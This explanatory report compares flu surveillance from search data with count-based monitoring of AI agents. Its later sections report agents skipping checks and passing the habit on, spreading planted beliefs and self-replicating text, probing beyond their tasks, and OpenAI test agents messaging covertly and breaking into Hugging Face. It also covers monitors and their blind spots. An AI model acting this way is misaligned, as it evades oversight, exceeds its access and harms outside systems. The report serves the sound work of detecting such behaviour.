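corrected estimate = last week's CDC figure + change in Google's estimate since last week

In week 3 this is 2.8 + (5.2 − 4.0) = 4.0. The estimate takes its level from CDC's figure and only the most recent change from the searches.

Lazer and colleagues used a regression to decide how much weight each part should get. In the version they published for the 2013/14 season, G is Google's estimate, C is CDC's figure, and CDC's data arrive two weeks late:

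estimate for week t = α + β₁·G(t) + β₂·C(t−2) + β₃·[G(t−2) − C(t−2)] + β₄·[G(t−3) − C(t−3)] + seasonal term

The terms in square brackets are Google's two most recent known errors. The seasonal term gives each week of the year its own usual level.

The table compares mean absolute error, the average size of the error in percentage points, whether the estimate was too high or too low. The first column of results covers a test period that ended in September 2013, and the second covers a period of about 30 weeks after Google updated its model.

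| Method | Before the update | 2013/14 season |
|---|---|---|
| Google's estimate alone | 0.486 | 0.211 |
| Older CDC data and time of year | 0.311 | 0.233 |
| Google and CDC combined | 0.232 | 0.085 |

In the earlier period, combining Google's estimates with CDC data roughly halved Google's error. CDC data alone were also more accurate than Google's estimates, even when the data were three weeks old. The national improvement in 2013/14 could have been due to chance because it was measured over so few weeks, but the combination also did better across the ten federal health regions, where the difference was statistically significant.

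The simple subtraction in the first table would have helped even in the worst weeks. It would have reduced the average error over the four weeks starting 30 December 2012 from 5.2 percentage points to 1.3. But simply repeating CDC's figure from the week before would have given an average error of only 0.6 points.

### Did the searches add anything?

Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, tested a rule that predicts that flu incidence will be the same as last week. Over the full run of Google's estimates, from March 2007 to August 2015, the rule's mean absolute error was 0.20, compared with 0.38 for Google. CDC often revises its figures as late reports arrive, so the researchers repeated the test with the figures CDC first published. The rule's error was still lower, at 0.27 compared with 0.42 for Google.

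A search-based model is therefore useful only if it improves on that rule. The best-known attempt is ARGO, short for "autoregression with Google search data", which Yang, Santillana and Kou (2015) described in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*. It combines past CDC figures with the popularity of about 100 individual searches. ARGO is refitted each week to the previous two years of data, so the weight it gives each search changes as people's habits change. It also discards searches that add nothing to the CDC data, and kept 14 on average.

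The next table gives each method's typical error as a multiple of the error from repeating last week's CDC figure, so a value above 1 means the method did worse than that simple rule. The typical error is the root mean squared error, which gives large errors extra weight.

| Period | Google Flu Trends | Google plus three recent CDC figures | ARGO |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2009 to July 2015 | 2.22 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
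| 2009 pandemic | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| 2011/12 season | 3.02 | 1.38 | 0.81 |
| 2012/13 season | 4.45 | 1.28 | 0.69 |
| 2014/15 season | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.44 |

ARGO beat the simple rule in every period, so the searches contained useful information. Its typical error over the whole period was about 0.2 percentage points. The researchers ran ARGO on past data, but for each week they gave it only the CDC reports available before that week.

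Adding recent CDC figures to Google's published estimate helped much less, and in the two seasons when Google's errors were worst, the combination was less accurate than the simple rule. Yang and colleagues point out that Google had already merged the searches into one number, so a later correction could not reduce the weight of only the searches that had become unreliable.

Kandula and Shaman got better results with a more flexible correction, a random forest, which averages many decision trees. They trained it on Google's current estimate and on Google and CDC figures from the previous three weeks. The correction reduced the mean squared error of Google's estimates by 44% in four ordinary seasons and by 89% in 2012/13. They argue that Google Flu Trends should have been judged as a supplement to CDC's data, which is how its designers had presented it.

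They also conclude that the corrected estimates were more accurate than CDC's own first reports, but their tables do not clearly support this. One table gives CDC's mean squared error as 0.301, compared with 0.215 for the corrected estimates, but another gives 0.143 for CDC's first reports. The 0.301 is probably the error when CDC's data are used to predict the following week. Even on that measure, CDC's data had a lower error than the corrected estimates in 2012/13 (0.431 versus 0.617).

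The corrected estimates were more clearly useful for forecasting. When Kandula and Shaman added them to a standard model that predicted flu one to four weeks ahead, the model's mean squared error fell by about 20%.

### Search data in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now mostly get search data from Google Trends, a public tool that rates a search's popularity from 0 to 100. Djorno, Santillana and Yang (2025) report in *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing* that the data have become less reliable. The tool takes a new random sample of searches each day, so the same request can give different numbers on different days. It also reports zero when too few people in an area make a search. A change in January 2022 made older figures hard to compare with newer ones, and at the start of 2024 the number of zeros in the study's data rose by 40%.

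When Djorno and colleagues added raw search data to a model that forecasts flu hospital admissions, the forecasts got worse. They then combined similar searches to avoid zeros, smoothed out the sampling noise and removed long-term trends. With the cleaned data, the forecasts were 58% more accurate nationally than those made without search data, and 24% more accurate for individual states. They tested this on past seasons, but the smoothing used no data from after each forecast's date.

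Results for COVID-19 are less encouraging. *Integrating Spatiotemporal Features in LSTM for Spatially Informed COVID-19 Hospitalization Forecasting* (2025) found that search data improved forecasts only slightly while admissions were rising, and made them worse at the peak and during the decline. The final model leaves out search data.

Most studies compare searches with doctor visits or hospital admissions, which miss people who stay at home. In *Evaluating Google Trends as a proxy for symptom incidence*, Asplin, Fyles and colleagues (2025) instead used a survey from the winter of 2023/24 that asked 111,752 people in England what symptoms they had and when these began. They compared the growth rates of new symptoms and searches. At the best time lag, the correlation was 0.81 for sore throat but only 0.25 for shortness of breath.

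The searches also came later than the symptoms, by 3 days for fever and 12 days for shortness of breath. People may wait a few days before looking up a symptom. Part of the lag may come from the survey, since the researchers had to estimate when symptoms began and may have put the date too early. Searches could still rise before official reports do, but they may not follow illness as quickly as Google's engineers hoped.

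*Learning from pandemics* (Mesquita, Loureiro and colleagues, 2026) also addresses the problem of choosing searches. It argues that a pandemic can help separate searches by ill people from searches by worried people. In 2009, fear peaked in spring, while the largest wave of illness came in autumn. The researchers sorted 42 flu-related searches into three groups by how their popularity changed during the pandemic. One group of nine had a sharp peak early in 2009 and a broader rise later.

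Models built on those nine searches estimated later flu seasons better than models built on random sets of nine. Their R² ranged from 0.90 to 0.97 across seasons, while the random sets averaged 0.56 to 0.81. In one season, however, about 40% of the random sets did at least as well. The researchers also identified the best group by its results in those later seasons, which a health department choosing in 2010 could not have seen.

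Google has returned to flu forecasting. Shamsi (2026), in *Google's AI ranks #1 for predicting flu hospitalizations*, reports that one of the company's AI models came first in the CDC's evaluation of forecasts of flu hospital admissions. The ranking is little evidence of how useful search data are, because a model can also learn from past admissions.

People are changing how they look for health information. In a survey of 297 people, Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, found that 98% used search engines for health information and 21% used AI chatbots. Tanatarova (2026), in *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare*, cites a March 2026 poll in which 32% of American adults had asked AI for health information or advice in the past year. In another poll, 29% used chatbots for this at least monthly. Google's results page now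 often starts with an AI-written answer, as *Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior in the Context of Google AI Overviews* describes.

These surveys did not measure whether people with flu now make fewer searches, and many people may use both chatbots and search engines. If a fifth of flu searches moved to chatbots, an uncorrected model would underestimate flu by about a fifth. A model like ARGO could adapt to a gradual move by using each new CDC report to update its estimate of how many searches a given amount of illness produces.

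The move from search to chatbots may be uneven across age groups, though. Yun and Bickmore found that chatbot users tended to be younger, and in the English study searches generally followed symptoms more closely in younger age groups. Search data might therefore lose some of the people it had represented best. Even a well-calibrated national estimate could then miss an outbreak that mainly affected the young.

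### When the reference data come too late

Recalibration relies on the latest known error to predict the current one. It can fail for a new disease, because people may search for it differently and the first reports that reveal the error arrive only after the disease has spread.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that flu-like illness normally accounts for 1% of doctor visits, and a new outbreak raises this to 2%, 3% and 5% over three weeks. People with the new illness make only a tenth of the usual searches, so the uncorrected estimates are 1.1%, 1.2% and 1.4%. If the reference data arrive one week late, subtracting the last known error gives corrected estimates of 1.1%, 2.1% and 3.2%. If the data arrive two weeks late, the corrected estimates are 1.1%, 1.2% and 2.3%.

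The corrected estimates rise, but almost entirely because of the late doctor reports. The searches add at most 0.3 of a percentage point. Late reports are good enough for correcting the estimates in an ordinary season, because the relationship between searches and illness changes slowly. In a new outbreak, however, officials most need an independent source before those reports arrive.

ARGO had this difficulty in the spring of 2009. In the week ending 2 May, when visits for flu-like illness jumped, its estimate was too low because past seasons gave no reason to expect flu in May. A week later, once it had the new CDC figure, ARGO shifted weight from the seasonal pattern to the searches. This quick recovery depended on CDC already having a network of doctors who reported the right syndrome.

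COVID-19 at first had no surveillance network like the one for flu, and no history of past seasons. Mesquita and colleagues describe how testing and reporting then kept changing, and how home tests replaced many laboratory tests without anyone systematically recording the negative results. If reported cases fall because fewer people go to a laboratory, a model recalibrated to those cases will estimate less disease from the same number of searches, reproducing the error in the reference data.

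Reference data can also be missing because an area is too small. Lazer and colleagues thought search data would be most valuable for very local estimates, which CDC could not practically produce. But without local figures, nobody can recalibrate a local estimate. There is reason to think local estimates would need recalibrating, because Kandula and Shaman found that Google's errors were much larger for states than for the regions containing them, especially in states with fewer than six million people.

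## How does behaviour spread among AI agents, and what could be counted?

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a file editor. At each step, the model receives a text containing its instructions, the results of its earlier steps and anything it has opened or been sent, then generates the next action. A note from another agent becomes part of this text, so it can change what the agent does next.

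Suppose an agent preparing a sales report finds that a check of the totals keeps failing. It skips the check and writes in a shared file that the check is unnecessary. The next day a second agent opens the file, skips the check too, and copies the advice into its own notes. Many agents start each session with no record of the last one except such notes, so the habit can outlast the session it began in, even though nobody intended it to spread.

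*No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies accidents of this kind in agents that serve several people in an organisation. Information that is correct for one user can enter the shared store and silently spoil another user's results. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) lists the main routes as messages between agents, shared memory, data passed through tools, and shared files. Closing one route may not be enough. In one study the survey covers, some agents whose memory was switched off passed goals on through shared files instead.

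Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, tested whether ideas can spread this way. They set up teams of six coding agents and gave one agent in each team a belief to spread, such as a love of whales or the supremacy of AI over humans. An AI judge read the other agents' memory files and counted an agent as infected only if its notes clearly advocated the belief. Harmless beliefs generally spread more easily. AI supremacy spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. A brief warning in an agent's instructions protected it almost completely.

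In a second experiment, the agents met in pairs, in chains of up to ten hand-offs. If an agent passes an idea to each agent it meets with probability p, the idea can keep spreading when each agent that has it meets more than 1/p others, or more than five if p is 20%. Many of the ideas changed as they spread. For example, a message about AI rights lost the part about rights after several hand-offs. Some altered messages spread as well as the originals.

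### A few agents do most of the spreading

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) has the most detailed figures on who infects whom. The researchers simulated three communities, each of 30 people from overlapping social circles, such as a book club or a group of former coworkers. Each person had one AI assistant, which read and wrote documents only when its user asked. The assistants could not contact one another, but the users passed the documents around. Three documents in each community contained text designed to spread. The researchers ran each community with four different models, for 12 runs of up to 60 time steps.

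Because the software logged every document that an assistant read, the researchers could trace each infection to a probable source. This let them calculate two standard measures from epidemiology. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of others that one infected agent infects. An outbreak tends to grow while R is above 1 and shrink when it is below 1. The dispersion parameter, k, describes how unevenly agents share the spreading. If the number of agents that each one infects follows a negative binomial distribution, the usual choice for such data, then

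variance = R + R²/k

share of agents that infect nobody = (1 + R/k)^(−k)

When k is very large, the number of others each agent infects varies no more than chance would produce, but when k is small, most agents infect nobody and a few infect many. With an R of 2, about 14% of agents infect nobody if k is very large, compared with 50% if k is 0.37.

| Model | Agents infected by the end | R for agents infected by step 15 | R for agents infected in steps 16–30 | k |
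|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60–80% | 1.32 | 0.94 | over 1,000 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 77–97% | 2.12 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 90–100% | 1.57 | 0.57 | 1.18 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 90–100% | 1.59 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

For all four models together, the early R was 1.66 and k was 0.79. In two of the models, the spread was about as uneven as in SARS and COVID-19, which are known for superspreading and have estimated k values of roughly 0.1 to 0.6. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the spread was not uneven at all, and no agent infected more than three others. R fell in every model as uninfected agents ran out.

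Across the 12 runs, 53% of the 318 infected agents infected nobody, while the top 20% caused 69% of the traceable infections. The three biggest spreaders were each the most widely read agent in their run. In one DeepSeek run, a document written at step 5 directly infected 14 agents over the next 41 steps. Those agents infected others, and the document led to 22 of the run's 30 infections.

That pattern resembles a contaminated water supply as much as a contagious person. The calculation attributes the 14 infections to the agent that wrote the document, but resetting that agent would not have stopped them, because the document stayed in circulation. In another run, the first assistant to read one of the original documents did not take up the text. Three others that read the same document later, together with the agents downstream of them, made up 25 of the 28 infections.

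These values of R are a poor guide to what happens outside a simulation. The researchers had refined the text until it spread, and an outside service kept it intact between hand-offs. In a test without that help, which used another model and smaller communities, one document fully infected 21% of assistants. The researchers also designed the large communities so that outbreaks would neither die out nor reach everyone too easily. They did not test the strongest models available.

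Each early R is also based on only 19 to 30 agents. One Kimi agent infected 19 others, and without it that model's early R would be about 1.4 instead of 2.12. The unevenness is more credible than the exact values because it also appears among agents infected by step 30, which had plenty of time to spread the text. Of these, 43% infected nobody and the top 20% caused 62% of the infections.

### Contagion or a common cause?

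Researchers know where the text started in a simulation, but outside one they may see only a rising count. Suppose the number of agents that skip a safety check goes from 10 to 20, 40 and 80 over four days. Each agent may have passed the habit to one other agent every day. Or the company may have installed a faulty update on machines in those same numbers, in which case no agent influenced another.

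The two explanations call for different responses. If the habit is contagious, the company needs to find the files and messages that carry it and keep other agents from reading them. If an update caused it, isolating agents will not help, and the company should withdraw the update. The count is the same in both cases, so it cannot show which explanation is correct.

In *Behind the Prompt*, Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026) faced this problem with data from Moltbook, a social network where every account belongs to an AI agent. They collected 370,737 posts by 46,872 agents from the site's first 12 days, in January and February 2026, and searched them for mentions of 47 tools and techniques. They classed each tool or technique as benign (such as Python), dual-use (such as automated trading) or risky (such as ways of making an agent ignore its instructions).

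They estimated a reproduction number for each class with the formula

R₀ = 1/(1 − f)

where f is the share of agents that mentioned something in the class, out of the 18,350 that mentioned any of the 47. For dual-use topics f was 71.7%, which gives 3.53. The figures for benign and risky topics were 2.33 and 1.26. As the researchers note, this formula gives a value above 1 whenever anyone mentions a topic at all. It assumes that the mentions spread from agent to agent, so it cannot be evidence that they did. The R in the simulated communities came from traced infections and is a different kind of number.

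The better evidence comes from a shuffling test. If agents pick up topics from one another, mentions should cluster in time more than they would by chance. To check this, the researchers shuffled the mentions' timestamps 1,000 times, without changing which agent posted in which community, and compared the real pattern with the shuffled ones. New York's scan statistic shuffles dates among patients for the same reason.

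| Class of topic | R₀ from the formula | Probability of the timing pattern by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-use | 3.53 | less than 0.001 |
| Benign | 2.33 | 0.005 |
| Risky | 1.26 | 0.993 |

Dual-use and benign mentions clustered in a way that would rarely happen by chance. Risky mentions, which a safety team would care about most, did not, even though the formula had put their R₀ above 1. Agents with similar instructions may have brought up the same techniques independently.

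Shuffling can rule out a cause that operates all the time, such as similar instructions, because such a cause would not bunch the mentions together, but it cannot rule out a cause that arises on a particular day. If a popular trading tool launched on a Tuesday, thousands of agents might mention it that week without reading one another's posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the two explanations without an experiment. It is also impossible to tell from a post whether the agent's owner dictated it.

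Records of what each agent read would allow a more direct test. Suppose 200 of 1,000 agents opened a file advising them to skip a check, and 60 of them (30%) then skipped it. If 240 of the other 800 (also 30%) skipped it, the file probably had no effect. If only 16 of the 800 (2%) did, the file is a likely cause, provided the two groups run the same model and do similar work.

A rising count can also come from one very active account. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that most of what looked like spread on Moltbook was one or a few agents posting the same thing repeatedly. About a third of the posts that Zerhoudi and colleagues collected had the same title and text as another post. Counting agents instead of posts avoids this problem, much as New York's program counts each hospital visit only once.

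### Following agents as a cohort

A count also needs a baseline, and hardly anyone knows how often agents do these things in ordinary work. Jiang and Colditz (2026), in *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, propose measuring this with a cohort study, in which medical researchers follow a defined group of people for years and record what they do and which diseases they get. They model their proposal on the Nurses' Health Study, which linked smoking to stroke among nearly 120,000 American nurses.

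In the proposal, each agent takes the place of a person, and the AI model it runs on takes the place of the person's genes. Time is counted in completed tasks, since some models work much faster than others. All agents get the same tasks, but nobody tells them how to behave. Software logs every action, and the researchers use rules fixed in advance to decide what counts as an event.

Jiang and Colditz gave 18 tasks to each of 200 agents built on nine models. They recorded "curiosity" when an agent opened a file in its task folder that it did not need, and "probing" when it went beyond its assignment, for example by searching the rest of the computer or trying something the system blocked. Curiosity occurred in 23% of the 3,600 tasks and probing in 18%. The odds of probing were about twice as high if the agent had shown curiosity earlier in the same task (odds ratio 1.96, 95% confidence interval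 1.08 to 3.55).

A second cohort of 106 agents did 20 data-analysis tasks each and gave a wrong answer or no answer in 30% of them. Agents that had checked the data more often in earlier tasks made somewhat fewer errors, but checking fell from 83% of agents' first ten tasks to 68% of their last ten.

This decline could easily be mistaken for contagion. If a company started 1,000 such agents on the same day, the share of tasks without a check would rise from 17% to 32%, even if no agent read another's work. A baseline for agents may therefore need to adjust for how many tasks they have done, as a baseline for flu adjusts for the time of year.

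The rates come from a test environment, and Jiang and Colditz warn that deployed agents may behave differently. Neither study measured transmission. A cohort could measure it if it also recorded whose output each agent had read. Even without that record, a cohort provides the number of agents that could have had an incident and did not, which incident reports lack.

### Candidate syndromes and who holds the counts

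Probing is already something like a syndrome for agents, because it groups several actions that a program can find in a log without anyone having to work out why the agent took them. The table lists other candidates.

| Possible count | Who holds it | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Errors, by type | The company running the agents | Behaviour that causes no error |
| Tool calls, such as opening files outside the task | The company running the agents, and sometimes the developer of the model | Harmful work done with ordinary tools |
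| Repeated phrases in posts, messages or notes | The platform for posts, the company for private notes | The same idea in other words |
| Edits and visits to web pages | The owner or host of each site | Activity on other sites, and often who is behind it |

Error counts are convenient because companies often log errors anyway, but a habit can spread without causing errors. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* describes hidden states that pass from one agent to another and that standard debugging misses. All 20 models in the study were susceptible to some degree.

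Phrases are easy to count on a public site. In *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, Yee and Koh (2026) searched Moltbook for phrases of two to five words that at least two agents had used. Among 90,704 agents over about three weeks, they found 10,323 "cascades" of posts that shared a phrase, a few of them very large. In the distribution they fitted, about one in 37 cascades above a given size is at least ten times that size, so a threshold based on a bell curve would fit poorly.

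Phrase counts can overstate or understate copying. Two agents can easily use the same two words by coincidence, so some of the cascades probably involved no copying. Yee and Koh point out that matching exact words misses agents that take up an idea and express it differently. In the smaller simulated communities, infected agents passed on the instruction to spread the text in 68% of the documents they wrote, but word for word in only 55%, so an exact search would have missed about a fifth of the copies.

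Seetharaman and Satter described a real example of agents editing web pages in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, a Reuters report of 4 September 2026. They wrote that agents linked to OpenAI made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers, beginning in May. The site's moderator began deleting pages in June, and outside researchers discovered the edits in late August.

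The wiki's baseline was very low, at about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*. The edit count was available on the wiki, but OpenAI would have held any logs of the agents' own actions. In a later Reuters report, the man who hosts that wiki and five other affected ones said OpenAI had not contacted him.

Other sites held other parts of the evidence. Fortune (2026) reports that Vanderbilt University's public statistics page showed agents requesting one news address tens of thousands of times. In Milwaukee in 1993, agencies likewise held records of water complaints and absences that nobody had combined.

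### What would confirm a case?

Any of these counts would need to be checked against reference data, which for flu might be laboratory test results. The nearest equivalent for an agent is to examine its memory files and logs. Papadopoulos and colleagues considered judging an agent from the full record of its actions, or by asking it questions afterwards, but found these measures noisy and used the memory file in the team experiments.

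Someone also has to decide what counts as a case. When *Share-Borne AI Virus* tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro in the smaller communities, 98% of agents stored the goal contained in the spreading text, but only 71% also stored enough of the instructions to pass it on. A company could count every agent that stored the goal if it wants to know how many might misbehave, or only those that can pass it on if it wants to know how far the behaviour could still spread.

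AI judges can do much of the examination, but people need to check them. A manual audit found no errors in the judge's labels in the simulated communities, but that was an easy test because the planted text was distinctive enough for a general-purpose classifier to pick out. A habit such as skipping a check would be harder to recognise. Jiang and Colditz had a human reviewer judge a sample of cases without seeing their program's answers, which is a better way to check labels for behaviour that nobody planted.

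Memory files can show that an agent has a behaviour, but not where it came from. To trace the source, investigators would need the record of what the agent read. They could also test whether a suspect passage transmits the behaviour by giving the file containing it to new agents in an isolated environment, and giving other new agents the same file without the passage. If only the first group took up the behaviour, the passage could transmit it. Only a company with access to the files could do this, so an outside health department for agents, if anyone set one up, would depend on the companies it monitored.

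Public incident databases are easier to get but much less reliable. The AI incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has at least two entries for the DseWiki case, both with AI-generated summaries. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates the start to May 2023, and OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates it to spring 2024. A program that used these entries as reference data would record one outbreak as two, both in the wrong year.

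## Which lessons hold for count-based alarms on AI agents, and which do not?

A count-based alarm cannot sound until affected agents add enough events to stand out from ordinary variation. Suppose a company counts how often its agents open files outside their assigned tasks. The count averages 10,000 per interval, with a standard deviation of 500, and the alarm threshold is three standard deviations above the mean, at 11,500. One agent then starts opening one extra such file per interval, and the number of agents doing this doubles at a steady rate.

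The alarm sounds once there are about 1,500 affected agents. Starting from one, this takes log₂(1,500), or about 10.6 doublings. The general formula is

doublings before the alarm = log₂[k·σ / (a·m)]

Here k is the number of standard deviations in the threshold, σ is the standard deviation, a is the number of agents affected at the start, and m is the number of extra events from each agent per interval. The table changes one number at a time.

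| Change to the example | Extra events needed | Doublings | Delay if a doubling takes 4 days | Delay if a doubling takes 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,500 | 10.6 | 42 days | 1 h 46 min |
| Standard deviation of 250 | 750 | 9.6 | 38 days | 1 h 36 min |
| Threshold of 2 standard deviations | 1,000 | 10.0 | 40 days | 1 h 40 min |
| Threshold of 5 standard deviations | 2,500 | 11.3 | 45 days | 1 h 53 min |
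| 100 agents affected at the start | 1,500 | 3.9 | 16 days | 39 min |
| 10 extra events per agent | 1,500 | 7.2 | 29 days | 1 h 12 min |

Halving the noise brings detection forward by one doubling time, whatever the other numbers are. That is four days for the disease but only ten minutes for the software. A company therefore gains less time from cleaner data than a health department does, but it also loses less time by setting a strict threshold. Raising the threshold from two standard deviations to five would remove nearly all alarms caused by chance and would delay detection by 13 minutes. The exception is a habit that stops spreading early. One that never reaches more than 100 agents adds at most a fifth of a standard deviation to the count, so an alarm in any one interval remains very unlikely.

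The calculation assumes that the doubling continues, that the expected count stays at 10,000, and that the counting interval is much shorter than the doubling time. Doubling cannot continue once most agents have the habit, and a company with 2,000 agents would get its alarm only when three-quarters of them had it. A long counting interval can be a bigger problem. Suppose the habit doubles every ten minutes, but the company counts events by the hour and each affected agent adds one event an hour. The second hour's count is only about 970 above the expected count, too few for an alarm. The third hour's is about 62,000 above it, and by the end of that hour the habit could have reached 260,000 agents.

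Checking the alarm also takes time. Half an hour of review hardly matters for a disease whose cases double every four days, but if the number of affected agents doubles every ten minutes, it grows from 1,500 to 12,000 during the review.

One case of fast spread is well documented. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. The agents began leaving messages in a service that supplied their software packages, and many went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that more than 50 agents joined within a few hours of the first message. About 1,200 had joined after five days. Growing from 1 to 50 agents takes 5.6 doublings, so if that took four hours,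 each doubling took about 43 minutes. The rise from 50 to 1,200 was much slower, at about one doubling a day, and part of it came from new batches of agents that OpenAI started on 10 and 11 July.

No single doubling time fits that whole episode, and one measured there might not apply elsewhere. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that researchers have to estimate the reproduction number separately for each deployment, because repeated contacts, limited capacity and shared causes of failure affect whether a behaviour spreads.

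The choice of what to count can matter more than the threshold. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, or roughly 570 an hour. If ordinary activity averaged 10,000 events an hour with a standard deviation of 500, that would raise the count by little more than one standard deviation. But the agents wrote their messages as the names of new folders, in a service they needed only for installing packages. A count of folders that agents created there directly would probably have been near zero beforehand, so a few dozen would have stood out.

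### A monitor tested on simulated agents

Nobody appears to have published a false-alarm rate for a count-based alarm on agents doing ordinary work, so applying the public-health lessons to agents is mostly reasoning by analogy. The nearest test is in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026), which tracked agents' answers instead of counting events.

Five agents ran on the model GPT-4o mini, each with a different set of facts. The agents learned from one another by asking questions, and the correct answers to 10 of the 50 questions changed over time. At each step, the monitoring program compared the whole group's answers with those at other steps and reduced the result to one number. It raised an alarm if that number was too many standard deviations from its mean over a baseline period.

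The program raised repeated false alarms with a fixed baseline, because the agents kept learning new answers. A moving baseline of the previous 200 steps avoided most of these. But a moving baseline can also absorb a harmful change that is slow enough, as the short baselines in disease surveillance can.

The researchers also simulated systems of up to 100,000 agents, with planted bad agents as injects. In theory, a threshold of three standard deviations gives a false alarm in 0.27% of checks, or about 13 in 4,800. In some settings, the runs without bad agents produced only 0 or 1 alarms in 4,800 checks. This suggests that the threshold was wider, relative to ordinary variation, than the theory assumes, which would also make real changes harder to detect.

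These results are some way from a working alarm. The largest simulations used a simple rule for looking up answers instead of the language model. The program also calculated the number for each step using later answers, which a live monitor would not have.

A false-alarm rate per check can also be misleading for a system that checks often. At 0.27%, one check a minute would give about four false alarms a day for every series. Matching New York's rate of one per 100 days would require a threshold of about 4.5 standard deviations if the numbers follow a bell curve. In the doubling example, this would delay the alarm by only 0.6 of a doubling. But activity on Moltbook, the social network for agents, has far more extreme bursts than a bell curve allows, so a real monitor might need a much higher threshold.

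### Alarms and the capacity to check them

New York set its threshold partly by how many alarms its staff could investigate, and a company that monitors agents has the same reason to do so. *StepShield* (2026) tests ways of catching rogue agents case by case, and its results give an idea of how many alarms to expect. Its best method, an AI judge, caught 95.4% of the rogue cases and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the others. Rogue cases made up 8.1% of the test set, and at that rate about 60% of the judge's alarms are correct.

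The paper calls 8.1% realistic, but many companies would hope for a much lower figure. If 1 session in 1,000 were rogue, fewer than 2% of the judge's alarms would be correct. At that rate, a company with a million sessions a day would have about 57,000 alarms to check each day.

Checking capacity is less of a constraint for agents than for patients because AI models can do much of the checking, though they can make mistakes. METR's team had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. The investigation used about $400,000 of computing credits.

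The harm from a false alarm also depends on the response it triggers. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which is about finding unauthorised agents on company computers, argues that a false alarm takes up only a few minutes of a security analyst's time. But if the response is a notice that an employee has to acknowledge, a detector that interrupts people every time they build software will lose their trust within a day.

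Following a sensitive first stage with quick triage also applies to monitoring AI agents. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company detected the July attack this way. A language model separated its security signals from the daily noise, and several signals together revealed the break-in. AI agents then analysed a log of more than 17,000 events to work out what had happened.

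OpenAI had an earlier warning but did not stop the tests. According to its technical report on the incident, a security tool raised an alarm on 27 June about scanning inside the research network. Staff traced it to a hacking test and found that the agents were using the package service to exchange messages, but advised that the test did not need to stop.

On 4 July, heavy use by the agents crashed the service. Staff then discovered that agents had gained administrator access, and they took the service offline and rebuilt it. But the leaders responsible for incidents did not see the significance of the messages. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by 11 July agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

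In disease surveillance, a familiar explanation is usually a good reason to dismiss an alarm, because a rise due to ordinary winter flu needs no special response. At OpenAI, the first alarm was correct and staff correctly attributed the activity to agents in a test, but those agents were the problem. Triage rules for agents should therefore require staff to check whether the behaviour is acceptable as well as where it came from.

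OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity that triggered one of its most serious alarms unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A health department could rarely adopt this rule, since closing a school or a water supply harms people when the alarm is false. Pausing an internal test mostly just delays work, but pausing agents that customers depend on could do much more harm.

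### Reference data, injects and updates

Google's flu estimates stayed too high for two years partly because Google did not correct them against CDC's reports. For agents, the equivalent of CDC's reports would be a random sample of sessions that people or AI judges examine closely at regular intervals, whether or not an alarm has sounded. If the judge's error rates are known, the company can correct for them:

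true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Suppose a judge as accurate as the one in *StepShield* flags 7% of the sample. The estimated true share of rogue sessions is then (7 − 5.6)/(95.4 − 5.6), or about 1.6%. With 10,000 sessions, the margin of error is about 0.6 percentage points. With 1,000, it is about 1.8 points, which is larger than the estimate. The correction depends on stable error rates. If a new model wrote in a style that raised the judge's false-positive rate to 7%, the company would calculate that 1.6% of sessions were rogue when none were.

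Close examination can also reveal changes in severity that a count would miss. OpenAI reviewed how often agents communicated without permission during one of the training runs behind the model that drove the attack. The overall rate stayed roughly constant, so an alarm on it would probably not have gone off, but the rate of the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

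Injects should be easier to use with agents than with diseases. A company can plant a harmless behaviour in a few agents on an isolated copy of its system and let it spread. This tests the logging as well as the alarm threshold, but only for patterns that somebody has thought of. OpenAI is adding automated probes that regularly check whether its controls work.

Some test results may be predictable in advance. *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (2026) describes groups of AI monitors that decided whether to escalate or dismiss security warnings. The researchers added a minority of agents that always argued for the same decision. They could use each group's behaviour without that minority to forecast how strongly its decisions would shift. The same calibration worked for groups of 24 and 48 agents.

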